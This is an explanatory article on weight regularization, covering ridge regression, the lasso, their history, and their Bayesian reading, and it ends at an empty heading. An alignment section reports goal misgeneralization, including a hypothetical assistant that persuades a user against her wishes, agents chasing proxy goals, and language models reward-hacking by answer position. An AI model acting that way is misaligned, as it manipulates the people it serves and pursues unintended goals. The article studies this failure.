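# Weight regularization as a simplicity preference: from ridge regression to AI alignment

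## What a weight penalty is and what it is hoped to do

Weight regularization is a way of training a statistical or machine-learning model so that its weights stay small. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what the model computes. In a linear formula they multiply the inputs, and a large neural network has billions of them. Training changes the weights to lower the training loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones on a set of examples. Weight regularization adds to that loss a penalty that grows with the size of the weights.

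Statisticians adopted the method to stabilize unreliable estimates, and later writers interpreted it as a preference for simple explanations. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies AI systems with unintended goals, have another reason to be interested in it. Many different rules can perform equally well in training, but only some of them are what the designers intended. If the intended rule tends to be simple, an easily added preference for simplicity might lead the model to learn it.

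### The penalized objective

A model with many weights can reach a low training loss by fitting chance details of its examples along with the pattern. This is called overfitting, and it leaves the loss much higher on new examples of the same kind than on the training examples. The *Weight Decay* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* has an example with only two weights. Two thermometers hang side by side, each with a little noise of its own, and a model multiplies their readings by two weights and adds the results. The weights (1, 1) and (501, −499) both sum to 2, so both models return twice the temperature whenever the thermometers agree. If one thermometer shows 20.0 degrees and the other 20.1, the first model returns 40.1 and the second −9.9. Training on the loss alone will still produce the second pair if, in a small sample, the gap between the readings happens to match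 the noise in the answers.

A weight penalty makes that pair expensive. Write L(w) for the training loss at weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The two common penalized objectives are

L(w) + λ(w₁² + w₂² + …), with an L2 penalty, and

L(w) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), with an L1 penalty.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect, and a very large λ drives every weight to zero, so the model gives the same answer to every input. In regression, penalizing the squares of the weights is called ridge, and penalizing their absolute values is called the lasso. In the thermometer example, the squared weights sum to 2 for the small pair and 500,002 for the large pair, so even with a tiny λ, the large pair's extra penalty outweighs its small reduction in training loss.

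Plain gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, moves each weight a little way down the slope of the objective. The slope of λw² is 2λw, so with step size η the update is

w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + 2λw) = (1 − 2ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w.

Under the L2 penalty, each weight shrinks by the fraction 2ηλ before the usual step on the loss. (Many textbooks write the penalty with λ/2, which makes the fraction ηλ.) With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a penalty strength λ of 0.05, the fraction is one per cent, so a weight of 10 loses 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 loses 0.001. This shrinking is called weight decay. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale the slope separately for each weight, so under them the penalty no longer shrinks every weight by the same fraction. A weight stops moving when the shrinking and the step on the loss cancel, so it stays large only if reducing it would raise the training loss appreciably.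 The L1 penalty has the same slope at every weight size, so it reduces each weight by ηλ per step, here 0.005. A weight of 0.1 that has no effect on the loss reaches zero in twenty steps.

Dive into Deep Learning also tests the L2 penalty on a problem with 200 inputs, 300 noisy training examples and a true rule that gives every input a weight of 0.1. On fresh data, the true rule would have a loss of 0.5 and a constant guess would have a loss of 1.5. Without a penalty, the training loss fell to between 0.2 and 0.3, below the true rule's 0.5, while the loss on fresh examples ended between 1.1 and 1.8 across four runs in different software. With the penalty, it ended between 0.75 and 1.04. Stopping training without a penalty after two or three passes through the data would have achieved most of that gain, since the loss on fresh examples was then 0.8 to 1.0, but the penalty's practical advantage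 in this case was that nobody had to find the right time to stop.

### Why something must choose among rules

Mark five points on graph paper at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5). The straight line y = x passes through all of them. So does the curve

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5),

since the product is zero at each of the five. At x = 6 the line gives 6 and the curve gives 126, and the five points cannot settle which is right.

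Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make this point precise by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They consider every rule that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range, then fix the output at three inputs, which leaves about 288 quintillion rules. For any other input, each of the nineteen possible outputs is given by the same number of these rules. Experience with earlier problems does not favour any output, because the same count applies to the step from old problems to a new one.

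A learner that beats chance must therefore have an inductive bias, which is whatever besides the data makes it settle on one rule among the many that fit. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define it as all of a model's assumptions, including the design of the network. A weight penalty is one of several contributions to it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this sort of contribution a soft inductive bias because it leaves every rule available but penalizes some more than others, whereas a hard restriction might permit only straight lines.

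A weight penalty favors the straight line over the wild curve above, but not over every curve through the five points. Multiplied out, the wild curve has weights of 275, −225, 85, −15 and 1 on the successive powers of x, and their squares sum to 133,701, compared with 1 for the line. (The constant term is usually not penalized.) Among all fifth-degree polynomials through the points, the one with the smallest sum of squares is slightly bent, and its sum is 0.44. It stays within a hundredth of the line between x = 1 and x = 5, but it gives 5.75 at x = 6 and about −21 at x = 10, where the line gives 6 and 10.

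The L1 penalty does select the line here, but only because of the units x happens to be in. Measuring x in half-units doubles every reading, and a bent curve then has the lower penalty under L1 too. Penalties on raw weights always depend on units in this way, so practitioners first bring inputs to a common scale. For polynomials, Wilson recommends penalizing higher powers more heavily, for example with the sum of γʲwⱼ² for some γ above 1. A larger γ gives a straighter curve. This works because someone decided beforehand to treat higher powers as more complicated.

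### Four things called simple

The literature uses "simple" for at least four properties, and the polynomials already show two of them coming apart.

One measure of simplicity is how small the weights are. *Weight Decay*, in the classic edition of Dive into Deep Learning, motivates this measure with the idea that the function that always returns zero is in some sense the simplest, so distance from zero can measure complexity. It adds that there is no single right way to measure that distance. Another measure of simplicity is how few weights are non-zero. For the two thermometers, (1, 1) has the smaller sum of squares and (2, 0) has fewer non-zero weights, while the absolute values sum to 2 in both cases. An L2 penalty tends to spread weight over many inputs, while an L1 penalty tends to concentrate it on a few.

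Smoothness is a property of the function, whatever weights produce it. In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) measure it by squaring how strongly the output changes with the input and averaging over the data. For a linear model, this measure equals the sum of squared weights. The equality fails in a deep network because the output depends on products of weights from many layers. Small weights still make a smooth function likely, and in the paper's experiments, networks with stronger L2 penalties were smoother.

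The last meaning is a short program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it in some fixed programming language. A linear formula with a thousand tiny, patternless weights is smooth, but any program for it has to list every weight. The function sin(αx) has one weight and a very short program (for a round value of α), but it oscillates as fast as one likes if α is large enough. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that this one-weight family is so flexible that its capacity is infinite by standard measures.

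Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a stronger objection. They know of no theorem that ties good generalization to the simplicity of an individual model, as classical theorems tie it to the limited capacity of a whole class of models. An individual model's simplicity also changes with the language or units used to describe it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the related point that any method of prediction amounts to a preference for short descriptions under some code. Wilson is more hopeful because some bounds on a model's error tighten as the model compresses into a smaller file, and researchers have computed informative bounds of this kind for very large networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if models that fit the data happen to be compressible, which depends on the data. On both views, the value of a simplicity preference depends on the task, so a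 claim that small weights help needs evidence from that kind of task.

### Ordinary generalization and the kind that matters for alignment

Tests of a weight penalty usually measure ordinary generalization, which is performance on new examples from the same source as the training data. A model can pass such a test with the wrong rule. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned location. The location rule worked on every new picture with the original arrangement, so this was not overfitting, and testing on such pictures could never have exposed it.

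*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives an everyday example with higher stakes. Suppose an AI assistant learned to arrange Alice's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic, when she met her friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" then led to the same bookings and earned the same approval. The restaurant is a proxy feature, one that matches the intended feature in training but can differ from it in use. The pandemic causes a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it encounters in use, and Alice now wants video calls. If the assistant keeps reserving tables, and persuades her to go when she objects, that is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit under distribution shift of a goal other than the intended one. Booking a table for the wrong day would instead be a failure of competence.

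Alignment-relevant generalization is the broader question of whether a model's goals, honesty and restraint, and not only its accuracy, carry over to situations unlike its training. Competence can carry over without them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that improving generalization in the ordinary sense may not help a model with the wrong goal, or may make it better at pursuing that goal.

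More recent work finds the same pattern in other settings. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A learned to choose answers by position. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes and then gave them pairs of objects to choose between. The agents tended to choose by shape more than by colour, although an agent trained only on red crosses, for example, had no evidence about which of the two mattered. In emergent misalignment, further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a language model behave worse in general. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts this as a recent case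 of unintended generalization.

Shah and colleagues argue that the problem arises in the same way as with the five points. Two settings of the weights both do well in training but behave differently afterwards, and inductive bias and chance determine which one training reaches. They suggest that developers who understood inductive biases well enough might be able to change them to favour the intended goal. A weight penalty is among the easiest parts of the inductive bias to adjust, because it is set by a single number. Whether it favours the intended goal depends on two questions.

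In linear models, small weights mean simple functions, if "simple" means smooth. In deep networks, whether they do depends on the network's design and on what "simple" means. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) goes as far as to claim the equality in its title.

The simplest function may not produce the intended behaviour. "Run to the right" is arguably a simpler rule than "find the coin, wherever it is", and Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal partly because they may rest on simpler features. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method based on the assumption that a simple solution is unlikely to hold across contexts and that a model should avoid it. But "find the coin" is simpler than a collection of special cases that happens to reach the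 coin on every training level, and a penalty that removed those special cases would do some good.

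## Ridge regression and the lasso: why statisticians began to shrink coefficients

Statisticians introduced the standard weight penalties in regression to get believable weights from data in which the predictors, or inputs, rise and fall together. That aim was narrower than finding simple rules.

### Least squares with correlated predictors

Linear regression predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of predictors. The usual way to choose the weights is least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors on the data. Put the predictors in a table X, with one row per observation and one column per predictor, and the observed values in a list y. The squared error is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives the equations

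X′Xw = X′y,

where X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Suppose the noise in y averages zero, has the same variance everywhere and is uncorrelated between observations. The Gauss–Markov theorem then guarantees that, among unbiased estimates that are linear in y, least squares has the smallest variance. (An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average over repeated samples.) But the smallest variance open to an unbiased estimate can still be enormous.

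Take two predictors with a correlation of 0.99, scale each so that its squares sum to 1, and let the true weights be (1, 1). Without noise, the equations are

w₁ + 0.99w₂ = 1.99

0.99w₁ + w₂ = 1.99

and the solution is (1, 1). If noise moves the right-hand sides to 2.06 and 1.92, the solution jumps to (8, −6). This is not bad luck. With a noise variance of 1, the gap between the two right-hand sides has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is exactly the gap in this sample. Each weight has a standard deviation of about 7 around its true value of 1, so with normally distributed noise it comes out negative in 44 per cent of samples. The sum of the two weights is far better determined, with a standard deviation of about 1. The sample contains plenty of evidence about what happens when both predictors rise together, and almost none about what happens when one rises and the other falls.

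### Tikhonov and Stein

Mathematicians outside statistics already knew of equations whose solutions change greatly when the measurements change slightly. They call a problem ill-posed if it has no solution, more than one, or one that does not vary continuously with the data. Many problems of inferring causes from measured effects, such as sharpening a blurred image, are ill-posed. (The pair of equations above is a milder case, called ill-conditioned.) The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov worked on such problems from the 1940s and published a general method in 1963. It minimizes the misfit to the measurements plus a small multiple of the squared size of the solution, so among solutions that fit about equally well, it selects a small one.

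The Queen's University course notes *Ridge Regression and The Lasso* describe ridge regression as the elementary form of Tikhonov's method, discovered independently. *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression* (Jensen and Ramirez, 2008) traces the formula back further, to numerical analysts writing in 1944 and 1955.

Within statistics, Willard James and Charles Stein undermined the case for unbiased estimates in 1961. They considered three or more unknown quantities, each measured once with noise of variance σ². The natural estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. James and Stein proved that multiplying all p measurements z₁, …, z_p by the factor

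1 − (p − 2)σ²/(z₁² + … + z_p²)

gives a smaller expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. For measurements of 3, 1, −2, 0.5 and 1.5 with a noise variance of 1, the factor is 1 − 3/16.5, or about 0.82. The five quantities need have nothing to do with one another. Shrinking helps because noise makes the measurements too large as a group: on average their squares sum to pσ² more than the squares of the true values.

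Correlated predictors make this inflation much worse. In the example above, the squares of the true weights sum to 2, while the squares of the least-squares weights sum to 102.5 on average. Shrinking every weight by the same factor cannot fix this, because the weights (8, −6) would still have a wrong sign. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) compared the methods in a simulation with 54 predictors and 100 observations. The least-squares weights were far from the true ones, the ridge weights were much closer, and the James–Stein version did not do well.

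### Ridge regression at DuPont

Arthur Hoerl trained as an engineer, worked on the Manhattan Project and became the first statistician at the chemical company DuPont. His son Roger tells the story in the University of Delaware's *Blue Hens Revolutionize Precursor to Machine Learning*. Hoerl and his colleague Robert Kennard kept getting regressions with a negative weight where the chemistry required a positive one. Hoerl proposed a remedy in 1962. Marquardt, another DuPont statistician, recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that Kennard circulated a long memorandum in 1963 containing virtually all the theory. It was not published until 1970, and Marquardt suspected that it would have taken another year without his prodding.

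Hoerl and Kennard (1970) explained in *Ridge Regression* why wild weights mattered to them. An equation with weights (8, −6) predicts well enough as long as both predictors keep moving together, so an analyst could treat it as a black box. But an engineer running a plant wants to know what happens when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Raising the first input by one unit would add 8 to the prediction but only 1 to the real output. Hoerl and Kennard called warning engineers not to use the equation this way "a useless caution in practice". The other common remedy was to drop predictors until the rest were no longer correlated, which left some of the plant's controls out of the equation.

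Hoerl and Kennard offered ridge regression as a way to avoid discarding predictors, and they judged it by mean squared error, the expected squared distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. They also wanted a method that would show how sensitive the weights were to the particular sample. They did not give simplicity as a reason for using it.

The ridge objective is the squared error plus λ times the sum of squared weights. Its slope is zero where

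(X′X + λI)w = X′y,

with I the identity matrix, so the only change to the least-squares equations is an extra λ at each place on the diagonal of X′X. At λ = 0.1, the two equations for the noisy sample become

1.1w₁ + 0.99w₂ = 2.06

0.99w₁ + 1.1w₂ = 1.92

and the solution moves from (8, −6) to about (1.6, 0.3).

To see how the shrinking is distributed, look along the eigenvectors of X′X. These are directions in the space of weights, at right angles to one another. If the weights move one unit along an eigenvector, the predictions change, and the squares of those changes add up to the eigenvalue d. In the example, moving both weights up together has d = 1.99, and moving one up and the other down has d = 0.01. Let c be the least-squares position along an eigenvector and u any other position. The squared error is then d(u − c)² plus a constant, so ridge minimizes

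d(u − c)² + λu².

The slope, 2d(u − c) + 2λu, is zero at

u = c × d/(d + λ).

At λ = 0.1, this shrinkage factor is 0.95 for the direction in which the two weights move together and 0.09 for the direction in which they move apart. Ridge therefore shrinks the estimate mainly in the direction that the data determine poorly, and leaves the other nearly unchanged.

Hoerl and Kennard recommended solving for many values of λ and plotting each weight against λ, a plot they named the ridge trace. For the noisy sample it passes through these values:

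| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −6 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4.5 | −2.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.41 |

They advised the analyst to pick a λ at which the weights have settled, their sizes are plausible and their signs agree with what is known about the process, provided that the squared error has not grown unreasonably. In this example, the second weight has the correct sign by λ = 0.1. The squared error has risen by 0.82, less than the noise in a single observation contributes on average. The more strongly the predictors are correlated, the further the weights can move for such a small increase in squared error.

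### What the bias buys

Ridge weights are biased, and Marquardt remembered theoreticians having trouble with that, because unbiasedness "had become enshrined as necessary" for a good estimator. The defence is a calculation. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue d, the least-squares estimate has variance σ²/d. Multiplying the estimate by d/(d + λ) multiplies its variance by the square of that factor, giving dσ²/(d + λ)². If the true position along the eigenvector is a, the ridge estimate falls short of it on average by λa/(d + λ). The mean squared error adds the variances and squared biases over all eigenvectors:

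Σ dσ²/(d + λ)² + Σ λ²a²/(d + λ)².

With σ² = 1 and λ = 0.1, ridge reduces the total variance in the example from about 100.5 to 1.28. The squared bias depends on the true weights. It is about 0.005 if they are (1, 1) and 1.65 if they are (1, −1), because (1, −1) lies entirely in the direction that ridge shrinks most. In both cases, the variance plus the squared bias is far below 100.5. For true weights of (8, −8), however, the squared bias is 106 and ridge does worse than least squares.

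Hoerl and Kennard proved that there is always some λ above zero with a lower mean squared error than least squares. Near λ = 0, the squared bias grows like λ², so its slope starts at zero, while the variance is already falling. A small enough increase in λ from zero must therefore reduce the error. The proof also shows that ridge regression beats least squares for any λ between zero and σ² divided by the largest a². That upper limit is 0.5 for true weights of (1, 1) or (1, −1), but only 0.0078 for (8, −8), where setting λ to the limit would reduce the error from 100.5 to about 57.

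The safe range of λ depends on the true weights, which nobody knows. If they could be arbitrarily large, no fixed λ would be safe. Hoerl and Kennard accepted this but replied that true weights do not become infinite in practice, so an analyst can usually find a λ that helps. Marquardt similarly thought that biased estimators had a better overall record on ill-conditioned problems, even though for every such data set there are some possible true weights for which they do not help.

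Later statisticians used Stein's ideas to get a stronger guarantee. By the time Casella published *Minimax Ridge Regression Estimation* in 1980, William Strawderman and Ronald Thisted had constructed types of ridge estimator that dominate least squares, meaning that their expected loss is never higher, whatever the true coefficients are, and is sometimes lower.

Ridge regression can achieve a low mean squared error and still be wrong about which predictor matters. Suppose the true weights are (2, 0), so the second predictor is only a proxy that happens to track the first. Ridge at λ = 0.1 then gives weights of (1.04, 0.86) on average. Its mean squared error is 2.9, a 34-fold improvement on least squares, yet nearly half of the total weight is on the proxy. Hastie states the general rule that two identical predictors receive identical ridge weights, and the weights of correlated predictors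 move toward each other. For an engineer who changes one input at a time, (1.04, 0.86) is still much better than (8, −6), but it splits the weight between the two predictors without identifying the right one.

Hastie also describes a way to get nearly the same weights without a penalty. Least squares is run on many copies of each of the n observations, with an independent random error of variance λ/n added to every predictor in every copy and y left unchanged. Averaged over these errors, the squared error on the original data rises by exactly λ times the sum of squared weights. At λ = 0.1, the increase is 10 for the weights (8, −6) and 0.26 for (1.6, 0.3). So in a linear model, an L2 penalty demonstrably helps against one kind of distribution shift, small independent errors in all the inputs. The random errors carry no information about which of two correlated predictors was intended.

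The value of λ means little by itself, since its effect depends on the eigenvalues. Statisticians therefore often report the effective degrees of freedom, which is the sum of the shrinkage factors:

df(λ) = Σ d/(d + λ).

This quantity equals the number of predictors at λ = 0 and falls toward zero as λ grows. It also measures how strongly the fitted values respond to noise in their own observations. In the example at λ = 0.1 it is 0.95 + 0.09 = 1.04, so the model has about as much freedom to fit noise as a regression on one predictor, even though both of its weights are non-zero. In this sense ridge simplifies a model by making it less flexible, without shortening its formula.

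### From shrinking to selecting: the lasso

Some data sets have far more predictors than observations. In genetics, for example, the predictors may be millions of single-letter variations in DNA. Infinitely many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, so least squares has no unique solution. Ridge has a unique solution for any λ above zero, and as λ approaches zero, this solution approaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. (The same criterion gave the slightly bent curve through five points in the previous section.) But ridge generally leaves every weight nonzero, so a geneticist who wants to know which variations matter still has millions to consider.

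Statisticians traditionally used subset selection, which keeps some of the predictors and runs least squares on those alone. Trying every subset of 20 predictors takes 1,048,576 regressions. Each predictor is also either kept or dropped entirely, so a slight change in the data can swap one set of predictors for another. In 1995 Leo Breiman proposed a gentler method, the non-negative garotte, which multiplies each least-squares weight by a factor of zero or more and limits the sum of the factors. The limit drives some of the factors to zero. Because the method starts from the least-squares weights, it has the same problems as least squares when predictors are correlated.

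Meanwhile, in signal processing, Scott Chen, David Donoho and Michael Saunders were developing basis pursuit, which represents a signal as a weighted sum of standard waveforms from a large collection. Many combinations can reproduce the signal exactly, and basis pursuit chooses the one whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values.

Robert Tibshirani's lasso, published in 1996, added a penalty to regression equal to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, multiplied by a constant. The name stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator" and, according to the Queen's University notes, is a play on "garotte".

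The lasso's behaviour is easiest to derive when the predictors are uncorrelated and their squares each sum to 1. The problem then splits into a separate one for each weight. If z is the least-squares estimate of a weight, the lasso minimizes

½(z − w)² + λ|w|.

For a coefficient w with least-squares estimate z, the lasso here minimizes ½(w − z)² + λ|w|, where the ½ only changes the scale of λ. For positive w, the slope is w − z + λ, which is zero at w = z − λ. This solution is positive only if z is greater than λ. For negative w, the slope is zero at w = z + λ, which is negative only if z is below −λ. If z lies between −λ and λ, neither solution is valid and the minimum is at w = 0. The lasso therefore moves every estimate toward zero by λ and stops at zero, a rule known as soft thresholding. With an L2 penalty of ½λw² in place of λ|w|, the minimum is at z/(1 + λ), so z is multiplied by the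 ridge shrinkage factor for d = 1.

The older selection methods fit the same scheme. Subset selection amounts to a flat charge of λ for any non-zero weight, and the garotte to a charge of λ times the factor that multiplies z. At λ = 1, estimates of 3 and 0.5 change as follows:

| Method | z = 3 | z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3 | 0.5 |
| L2 penalty (ridge) | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| L1 penalty (lasso) | 2 | 0 |
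| Garotte | 2.67 | 0 |
| Subset selection | 3 | 0 |

The exact zeros come from the slope of the penalty at zero. If a weight starts at zero and has z = 0.5, raising it slightly reduces the squared-error term at a rate of 0.5 but increases the L1 penalty at a rate of λ = 1, so the weight stays at zero. The L2 penalty has no slope at zero, so any non-zero z, however small, produces a non-zero weight. A drawback of the L1 penalty is that it also takes a full unit off the large estimate, which may have been accurate. Subset selection leaves the large estimate unchanged, but its output jumps from zero to the full value as z passes a cut-off, whereas the lasso's output rises continuously.

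The lasso also produces zeros when the predictors are correlated. In a two-weight example from the Queen's University notes, the unpenalized optimum is (0.95, 2). Limiting the sum of the squared weights to at most 1 moves the optimum to (0.254, 0.967), while limiting the sum of their absolute values to at most 1 moves it to exactly (0, 1). The first limit confines the weights to a disc, and the second confines them to a square whose corners lie on the axes, where one weight is zero. The contours of the squared error often touch the square first at a corner.

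When two predictors are highly correlated, a zero from the lasso is weak evidence about which one matters. In the earlier example, the two predictors had correlation 0.99 and true weights (2, 0). As λ decreases from a large value, the lasso first gives a non-zero weight to whichever predictor matches y more closely in the sample. The right predictor's advantage is only 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so with normally distributed noise the lasso starts with the proxy in about 45 per cent of samples. Ridge would split the weight between the two. In 2005 Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie combined both penalties in the elastic net, which still produces zeros but handles correlated predictors better.

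Which penalty is better depends on the problem. Hastie explains the difference through the priors that correspond to the penalties (Gaussian for ridge, Laplace for the lasso). Ridge suits problems in which many predictors each have some effect, and the lasso suits problems in which a few predictors account for most of the effect.

### Choosing λ

Since the best λ depends on the unknown true weights, an analyst can only estimate it. An analyst using the ridge trace chooses λ by judgement. In cross-validation, the analyst instead fits the model to part of the data at several values of λ and keeps the value whose fit best predicts the rest.

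The most thorough version sets aside one observation at a time. Ridge regression needs only one fit for each λ to do this, rather than n, because the error on observation i when it is left out equals its ordinary error divided by 1 − Rᵢᵢ, where Rᵢᵢ is the share of an observation's own noise that passes into its fitted value. These shares add up to the effective degrees of freedom, df. Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979), in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*, simplified the calculation by using the average share, df/n, for every observation. Li, in *From Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimates to the Method of Generalized Cross Validation*, later proved consistency results for the method, including for ridge regression, which support its use when data are plentiful.

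With little data, the criteria for choosing λ can give very different values. Jensen and Ramirez applied five common criteria to a regression of monthly working hours at 17 US naval hospitals on five strongly correlated predictors, such as patient load and occupied bed days. The values ranged from 0.0004 to 0.617, a factor of about 1,500. Columbia Public Health's methods guide *Ridge Regression* reports that there is no consensus on which criterion is best.

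Cross-validation tests only how well a model predicts new data of the same kind it was trained on, so more of that data would not help it detect a proxy. In the example with true weights of (2, 0), moving one unit of weight from the right predictor to the wrong one barely changes the predictions as long as the two keep their usual correlation. The λ that cross-validation selects may therefore be too large or too small for a setting where that correlation no longer holds.

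### Units and the dispute over foundations

Least squares gives the same predictions in any units, but a penalized fit does not, as we saw with the polynomials. Suppose a single predictor, measured in metres, has squared values that sum to 1. At λ = 1, ridge multiplies the least-squares weight by 1/(1 + 1), which halves it. In centimetres the squared values sum to 10,000, so the factor is 10,000/10,001 and the penalty has practically no effect.

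Hoerl and Kennard already used the common remedy of standardizing the predictors, and Marquardt later defended it. The penalty then depends on how much each predictor varied in the sample. If an engineer held the temperature nearly constant while collecting data, one standardized unit of temperature is a fraction of a degree, so a modest standardized weight can correspond to a large effect per degree. Statisticians still have to decide what counts as an equally large change in two different predictors, and standardizing bases that decision on the spread of the sample.

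The sharpest attack on ridge regression also stemmed from units of measurement. Hoerl and Kennard had given a second description of the ridge solution, as the one with the smallest squared error among all weight settings of a given length (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Jensen and Ramirez declared this false and spoke of "an irreparable void in the foundations". In the hospital data they used as evidence, the length of the ridge solution fell from 395 at λ = 0 to 12 near λ = 0.1, then rose to 251 at λ = 1. The solutions at λ values of about 0.081 and 0.12 both had length 31.5, but the second had the larger squared error, so it could not be the best of its length.

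Kapat and Goel (2010), in a reply also titled *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, traced the anomaly to a mismatch in units. Jensen and Ramirez had penalized the weights on standardized predictors but measured the length after converting the weights back to the original units. When the penalty and the length use the same units, the length always falls as λ rises, because every factor d/(d + λ) in the derivation above gets smaller. In the hospital data, the converted length came almost entirely from the weight on patients' average stay in days, which went from −394 through zero to +251.

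In *Anomalies in Ridge Regression*, Jensen and Ramirez (2010) wrote that they "mostly concede their corrections" but kept their main thesis, that ridge regression as practised does not rest on a limit on length, because analysts choose λ and never specify a length. This is a fair description of practice, but it does little to weaken the case for ridge regression. The ridge solution minimizes the penalized objective whether or not anyone specifies a length, and Jensen and Ramirez had already accepted the theorem on mean squared error for a fixed λ. The theorem does not automatically cover a λ chosen from the same data, because that λ varies with the noise.

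Another of their criticisms holds up better. Hoerl and Kennard had claimed that at some λ the system would behave as though the predictors were uncorrelated. Jensen and Ramirez found that in the hospital data the correlations among the estimated weights weakened at first and then grew strong again. The same happens in the two-predictor example, where the correlation between the estimated weights is −0.99 at λ = 0, −0.29 at λ = 0.1 and +0.92 at λ = 1. A heavy penalty reduces the variance of both estimates but also makes them vary together, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

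## Weight penalties read as priors and as code lengths

The idea that small weights are more plausible or simpler than large ones came from rewriting the penalized objective so that the penalty becomes either a prior (a probability distribution over the weights held before seeing the data) or the number of bits needed to write the weights down. Hoerl and Kennard's case for ridge regression did not require this idea.

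### The penalty as a prior

Suppose each observation equals the model's output plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Suppose also that an analyst, before seeing any data, regards each weight as an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ². By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density of the weights, meaning their density given the data, is proportional to

exp(−squared error/2σ²) × exp(−(w₁² + w₂² + …)/2τ²).

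The setting of the weights with the highest posterior density is the MAP estimate (for maximum a posteriori). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² turns the search for it into the minimization of

squared error + (σ²/τ²)(w₁² + w₂² + …).

This is the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². The penalty should be stronger when the data are noisier or when we believe more firmly that the weights are small.

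In the previous section's two-predictor example, the noise variance was 1, so λ = 0.1 corresponds to τ² = 10, which expresses a belief that each weight probably lies within about 6 of zero. The least-squares weights (8, −6) fit the data better than the ridge weights (1.6, 0.3), but their likelihood is only 1.5 times as high. The prior density is 130 times as high at the ridge weights, so the posterior density is about 86 times as high there.

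Dive into Deep Learning used this formula to set the penalty in its experiment with 200 inputs. A noise variance of 1 and a typical weight of 0.1 give λ = 100 for the summed squared error. The book instead minimizes half the average squared error over 300 examples plus half of λ times the sum of squared weights, so λ becomes 100/300, or one-third. It would be smaller still with more examples, because the data accumulate while the prior counts only once. The right τ was known because the weights had been generated for the experiment.

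Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, arrived at the same ratio in 1991 without starting from a prior. They looked for the λ that minimizes a linear network's expected error on new inputs. The reason the ratios agree is visible in the previous section's formula for the mean squared error along one eigenvector,

(dσ² + λ²a²)/(d + λ)²,

where d is the eigenvalue and a is the true position. The slope in λ is zero at λ = σ²/a², whatever d is. If a² averages τ² in every direction, one λ is best for all of them. An analyst can therefore use the formula without believing that nature draws weights from a Gaussian, as long as τ² matches their real size.

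The L1 penalty follows in the same way from a Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to exp(−|w|/b). The MAP estimate then minimizes

squared error + (2σ²/b)(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

A Laplace distribution has a higher peak at zero than a Gaussian of equal variance, and much more probability far from zero. A weight more than four standard deviations from zero is about 55 times as likely under the Laplace distribution.

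A Laplace prior spreads its probability continuously, so it gives no probability to a weight being exactly zero. The lasso can still produce exact zeros because its estimate is the peak of the posterior, which can be at zero. For the estimate z = 0.5 from the previous section, which the lasso set to zero at λ = 1, the posterior with a noise variance of 1 has 63 per cent of its probability above zero and a mean of 0.24. The difference between the lasso estimate and a typical draw from the posterior grows with the number of weights. If a thousand uncorrelated predictors all have true weights of zero, the lasso at λ = 3.7 returns a thousand zeros in about four samples out of five. A random draw from the same posterior has no zeros, and its squared weights sum to more than 100 on average.

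A spike-and-slab prior expresses sparsity because it puts positive probability on a weight being exactly zero. If half the probability is at zero and half is on a Gaussian of variance 1, a weight estimated at 0.5 still has a 57 per cent probability of being zero.

### The penalty as part of a message

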